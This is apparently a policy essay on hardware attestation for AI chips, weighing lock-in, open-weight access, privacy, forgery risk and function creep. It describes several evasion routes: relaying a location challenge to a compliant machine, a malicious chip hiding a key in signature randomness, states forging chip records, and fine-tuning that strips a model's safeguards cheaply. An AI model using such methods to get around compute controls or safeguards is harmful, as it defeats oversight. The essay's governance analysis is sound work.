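Stanford CIS published a compromise in which a false report is sent with an encrypted true one that a court can open later. This would suit some uses of AI, such as a self-driving car, where an accident investigator could wait to learn which model was driving. A hospital would need the true report sooner, because a court can't undo the copying of patients' records. Decrypting the true report also required the chip maker's help, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

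A more modest part of Schoen's case still applies. Even if an operator has no right to falsify its chips' reports, it can reasonably ask to see everything in them and to send only what the check needs.

The table rates how far each of the four objections applies to the three AI uses.

| Objection | Attested inference | Chip location | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Moderate | Moderate | Strong between rival states |
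| Exclusion of open software | Weak while voluntary, strong if compulsory | Weak for data centres | Depends on the size threshold |
| Loss of privacy | Weak, since privacy is usually the purpose | Moderate, because of the extra data collected | Strong, but mainly about trade secrets |
| Weak protection against forgery | Moderate | Moderate against smugglers, strong against states | Strong |

### Lock-in when one company makes most of the chips

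Much of operators' dependence on chip makers is unrelated to attestation. An operator with 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs already needs NVIDIA for drivers, repairs and the next generation of chips. Attestation also gives NVIDIA a continuing say over chips it has already sold, because NVIDIA certifies their keys and publishes the measurements that count as good.

A customer of attested inference can change provider, but the new provider probably uses NVIDIA's chips too. Switching to another maker's hardware takes more work, since Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own form of evidence. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes pairing the evidence with a small program that checks it, so that a customer needs only a safe way to run such programs. This would make switching easier, but the customer would still have to decide whose signature on the program to accept.

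A customer can check a GPU's location without the manufacturer's keys if the cloud company cooperates. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does this by identifying the GPU from a physical fingerprint and using network timing to limit how far away it can be. A dishonest operator could forward the verifier's challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere and return that machine's quick reply. An export regulator expects some operators to be dishonest, so it probably needs a key inside the chip, and the chip's maker controls that key.

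For training compute, lock-in becomes a national security issue. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, points out that if the United States imposes controls on everyone's chips, other countries can't confirm that it isn't also making chips without them, or rule out backdoors known only to the US government. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation moves the need for trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier but doesn't remove it.

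Zero-knowledge proofs might replace some of the trust in manufacturers. Such a proof shows that a computation satisfied a rule without revealing the computation's contents, and it doesn't depend on a manufacturer's key. But applying these proofs to the total compute of a large training run is still a research problem.

Vipra expects hardware controls to push other countries into building their own chips, and notes that India, China and the EU already support RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. If that happened, the controls would reach fewer chips but still give governments more power over the ones they did reach. Much of this argument concerns controls that can shut chips down, combined with export bans that would give China a reason to build its own chips even without the controls. A signed location report gives a country a much weaker reason to build its own.

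### What happens to open models and small developers

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such models let people keep sensitive data on their own premises, work offline and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams responding to an attack can also run these models on their own machines.

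Voluntary attestation takes none of this away, because people who run a model on their own computer don't usually need a signature to know which model it is. Problems would start if regulators or large customers accepted work only from attested hardware. Patel, in *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, predicts that people could then run "compliant workloads" only on certified chips. Patel cites no existing rule of this kind, but banks' use of Play Integrity shows that such a requirement could develop without a law.

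A clinic that runs a downloaded model on an old server would have to buy new hardware or send its patients' data to a cloud company. A university laboratory with gaming GPUs would face the same choice. A new chip maker would have to build secure hardware and persuade verifiers to list it before making its first sale. Small developers who rent computers might notice only a higher price, since the cloud company would handle attestation.

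The details of a rule could exclude fairly modern equipment. For example, a rule requiring attestation through NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence would exclude the H100, even though the H100 supports other attestation methods.

#### The case that attestation would make open release safer

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that AI models can be both open and safe. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses largely on countries that can't train their own models. By one count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. Elsewhere, one of the few ways to use AI without sending data abroad is to download a model small enough to run on ordinary servers.

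If richer countries restrict these models, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. The restrictions would also miss much of the danger. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it (giving it a little extra training) on as few as ten harmful examples. The attack worked on the downloadable Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

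Gomes concludes that governments should watch the hardware instead of the files, and proposes three rules to start with.

1. Attested hardware keeps a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved, attested machines, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are complying. A chip that misses its deadline loses some of its abilities but doesn't shut down at once.

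Offline computers could check a licence locally and renew it when someone delivers a replacement. Older chips would remain outside the rules until their owners replaced them. Gomes accepts this, comparing it to the phase-out of leaded petrol.

#### The case against

The first rule wouldn't catch the attack that motivates it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on ten examples of 500 tokens each, and goes through them five times:

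6 × 70 billion × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations

One of the chips in the earlier data centre example, running at 40% of its full speed, could do the computation for this attack in under half a minute. The European Commission uses 10²³ operations, about ten million times as many as the attack needs, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A threshold low enough to record the attack would also record almost every student project. Gomes makes this criticism of the EU's rules, and it applies equally to a log that only records computations above a threshold.

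The second rule conflicts with open release. Anyone with an ordinary copy of the weights can run the model on an older chip that doesn't enforce the rule. To bind the model to approved machines, its developer would have to encrypt the weights and give the key only to those machines. That would fail Gomes's own definition of open weights, under which people can run and adapt a model without continuing to depend on a provider.

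The FlexHEG design includes a version of this arrangement, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer could send an encrypted model to chips in another country, and the chips would run it with its safeguards in place. The recipient could use the model privately, and the developer couldn't revoke that use, but the recipient couldn't read or change the weights. This would be better for many countries than access through a foreign company's service, and safer for the developer than publishing the weights. However, a government couldn't adapt the model to a local language, and security researchers couldn't examine it.

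Gomes is therefore persuasive about sharing models that would otherwise stay closed, but much less so about models that anyone can already download. Attestation could help with open models in a simpler way. If a company hosts one, its customers can download the same weights, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. The host would need to use a published version of the file, since even a harmless change in format alters the hash. With a closed model, customers would have to rely on an auditor.

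### A person's browsing and a company's secrets

The privacy objection to attestation is weaker for AI training records than for browsers, except where the records contain other people's data. Web users have an interest in keeping advertisers from learning what they read, whether or not that information has commercial value. A developer's interest in keeping its training methods secret is mostly commercial, and governments already require companies to disclose commercial information to tax inspectors and safety regulators under confidentiality rules.

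In attested inference, the server provides evidence about itself, largely to protect the user's privacy. Anonymous tokens can therefore still hide the user's identity, as Apple's do for Private Cloud Compute. Location checks raise a greater privacy problem when they collect a chip's workload and network connections as well as its position.

Apple's tokens and Mozilla's alternative relied on unlinkability to protect people, but unlinkability conflicts with compute accounting. If a developer's chips submitted anonymous records, a verifier who received 10,000 of them couldn't tell whether they came from 10,000 chips or from 5,000 chips that each reported twice. The verifier also couldn't tell which chip had stopped reporting.

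Direct Anonymous Attestation suggests a partial solution. It uses a base number to help determine each chip's pseudonym. If that number changed every month, each chip would have one pseudonym per month, and the verifier could count the pseudonyms without tracking any chip from one month to the next. An inspector standing beside a chip could have it produce that month's pseudonym and use that to find its record. But if only 9,990 pseudonyms arrived from 10,000 chips, nobody could tell from the pseudonyms which ten chips were missing. An export regulator needs to know that, so this solution suits a limit on total training better than a search for smuggled chips.

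Secrets might also leak through the evidence itself. Schoen warned in 2003 that a dishonest manufacturer could hide information in attestation certificates. Many signature methods use a number that is supposed to be random, and a malicious chip could choose that number to encode something. If each signature carried 32 hidden bytes and the chip signed once a second, leaking a one-trillion-byte model would take about 1,000 years, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single signature. A state that let a rival's chips send signed messages abroad would have to worry about this even if the messages appeared to contain very little.

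### Spammers, smugglers and states

A web token can be useful even if criminals can buy one, as long as it costs a spammer more than the spam earns. Many chip smugglers are also motivated by profit. If extracting a chip's key costs more than the extra profit from selling that chip in China, a location check could stop most commercial smuggling even if it can be broken.

A treaty can't rely on the cost of tampering in this way. If breaking into each chip's enclosure cost $10,000 (an invented figure), a state could falsify the records of all 314 H100s in Shavit's example for about $3.1 million, which is trivial compared with the value of a secret military model.

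The risk of discovery is the better protection. If those 314 chips were among 100,000 and each had visible damage, inspectors who examined about 730 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. That number is manageable, and in this respect data centres are easier to police than phones. Ansari argues for requiring that tampering leave evidence, as with the seals on nuclear material, rather than requiring hardware that nobody can open.

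Existing products fall short of what a treaty would need. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that companies don't typically design commercial versions of these technologies to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company checking its own servers is in a minimally adversarial setting. A treaty partner who cheats while trying to appear honest is in a covertly adversarial one, where inspections are most useful because the partner has something to lose from being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, a state refuses inspectors, which a better signature can't fix.

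Attested inference is somewhere between the first two. A cloud company owns the machines and could attack them, but it would lose customers if anyone found out. That deterrent may satisfy a customer with ordinary business data, but it probably shouldn't satisfy one whose data interests a foreign intelligence service.

### New uses for a mechanism already in place

Critics of consumer attestation often worried more about later uses than the first one. The AI cases strengthen that worry. When NVIDIA introduced its optional monitoring software, it said the tool would help customers find overheating equipment, power spikes and failing parts. Within a year it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use the same tool to verify chips' locations for American export audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports.

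Customers may accept such a change before anyone forces them to. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool "by all means" if that helped get its customers approved. He also complained that the new American export rules added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

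A verifier could bring about a similar expansion without changing the hardware. Suppose its allowlist contains three versions of a GPU driver, and it replaces them with a fourth that also records what kind of work the GPU is doing. Operators who need a passing verdict to keep their customers or export licences would then have to install the fourth version, even though no law requires it.

Some supporters of chip governance openly plan to build on existing features. In the path Petrie and colleagues sketch, companies first buy confidential computing to protect their models, then governments require similar features for some exports and later adapt them for an international agreement. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) refers to its authors' earlier proposal for a remote off-switch. That proposal would use security hardware already in chips, because this was the fastest way to deploy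 an off-switch.

Vipra calls this kind of change "function creep" and compares it to facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. The episode shows that a company's promise about how it uses attestation today is poor evidence of how the company will use it in a year, especially when a government wants something else. A new use isn't necessarily an abuse, though. Chip smuggling is a real problem, and NVIDIA announced its new requirement publicly.

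### Design rules and their costs

Android phones show the danger of relying on a single verifier. If Google's service rejects a phone, the owner has no other verifier that their bank will accept. Attestation systems for AI should therefore have several verifiers, none owned by a company that competes with the products it judges. A second verifier wouldn't solve the problem if it also kept a closed list. GrapheneOS (2026) accuses Volla, Murena and iodé, which make a European rival to Google's service, of designing it to admit their own products and shut out everyone else's.

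More verifiers also mean more disagreements, and somebody has to decide how to resolve them. Suppose three verifiers each wrongly accept 5% of bad machines and wrongly reject 1% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for acceptance | Bad machines accepted | Honest machines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier only | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
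| All three | 0.01% | 3% |

Requiring two of three verifiers to agree is better on both counts than using one. But the calculation fails if the verifiers share their sources. If all three got a GPU's expected measurements from NVIDIA, as in the procedure *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, they would make the same mistakes. Independence would require at least a second organisation to test the firmware and publish its own list of expected measurements, which is expensive.

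GrapheneOS can fail Google's certification for a reason unrelated to security, so verifiers should publish their allowlist criteria and allow appeals. An AI chip maker or a small cloud company should be able to read the tests, take them, and appeal a refusal to someone other than the verifier. Gomes would also give civil society groups access to the audit logs and the right to challenge decisions. These measures cause delay and give some help to attackers, who can study the published tests for gaps. A verifier may need to reject a dangerous driver immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

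The example of Apple's Private Cloud Compute suggests publishing the measured software, because a hash means little to people who can't examine the program behind it. FlexHEG's designers reached the same conclusion about their guarantee processor. Gomes would require only an open interface for verification and let manufacturers protect their designs with patents. That might be enough for competition between suppliers, but a rival state would want to check a product's exact code and circuits for a backdoor, and a patent needn't disclose those. Full publication lets competitors copy the engineering for free and shows attackers how the system works, so some companies would refuse to take part unless a government or a large customer insisted.

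Web Environment Integrity's broader uses required control over people's browsers, which is a reason for AI attestation to prove no more than its purpose requires. A location check doesn't need the workload data that Fleet Intelligence collects for maintenance, so NVIDIA could separate the two and let operators keep the maintenance data to themselves. A regulator would then have less information for investigating anything odd, much as Google's engineers feared that fully anonymous tokens would hide their mistakes.

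A narrow claim also needs safeguards against later expansion. Gomes proposes that rules expire unless the participating governments renew them, and that several parties must approve any enforcement action. Both requirements could also apply to additions to what a chip reports. They would slow the response to a real emergency, and one party could block a sensible change.

Attestation requirements should apply only above a size threshold, because a hobbyist can't bear the costs that a large data centre can. The clearest example is Shavit's decision to leave personal computers out of his inspections. The threshold should be set in exported chips when checking for smuggling, and in total operations when checking training. The requirements shouldn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

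Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, and it goes out of date. According to figures Ansari cites, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose latest model took 10²⁴ operations would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ about 20 months later. One proposal would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep it focused on the largest models. But developers are also learning to get more capability from each operation, which is a reason to lower it. A government has to keep reviewing the threshold and accept that it will sometimes exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one.

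The December 2026 warnings are a reason to decide in advance what happens when keys fail. Under Gomes's third rule, a chip that can't prove its compliance loses some of its abilities. If a verifier had to revoke a whole generation of keys, every honest owner of those chips would miss the deadline at once, and hospitals or public services might lose computing power. A grace period would prevent that, but it would also give a cheating developer time to train without reliable records, so inspectors would have to visit the largest data centres in the meantime. Manufacturers can shorten this period by building in a second signature method and recording a separate secret for each chip at the factory. Both measures add to the price of every chip, and the factory's list of secrets would need guarding.
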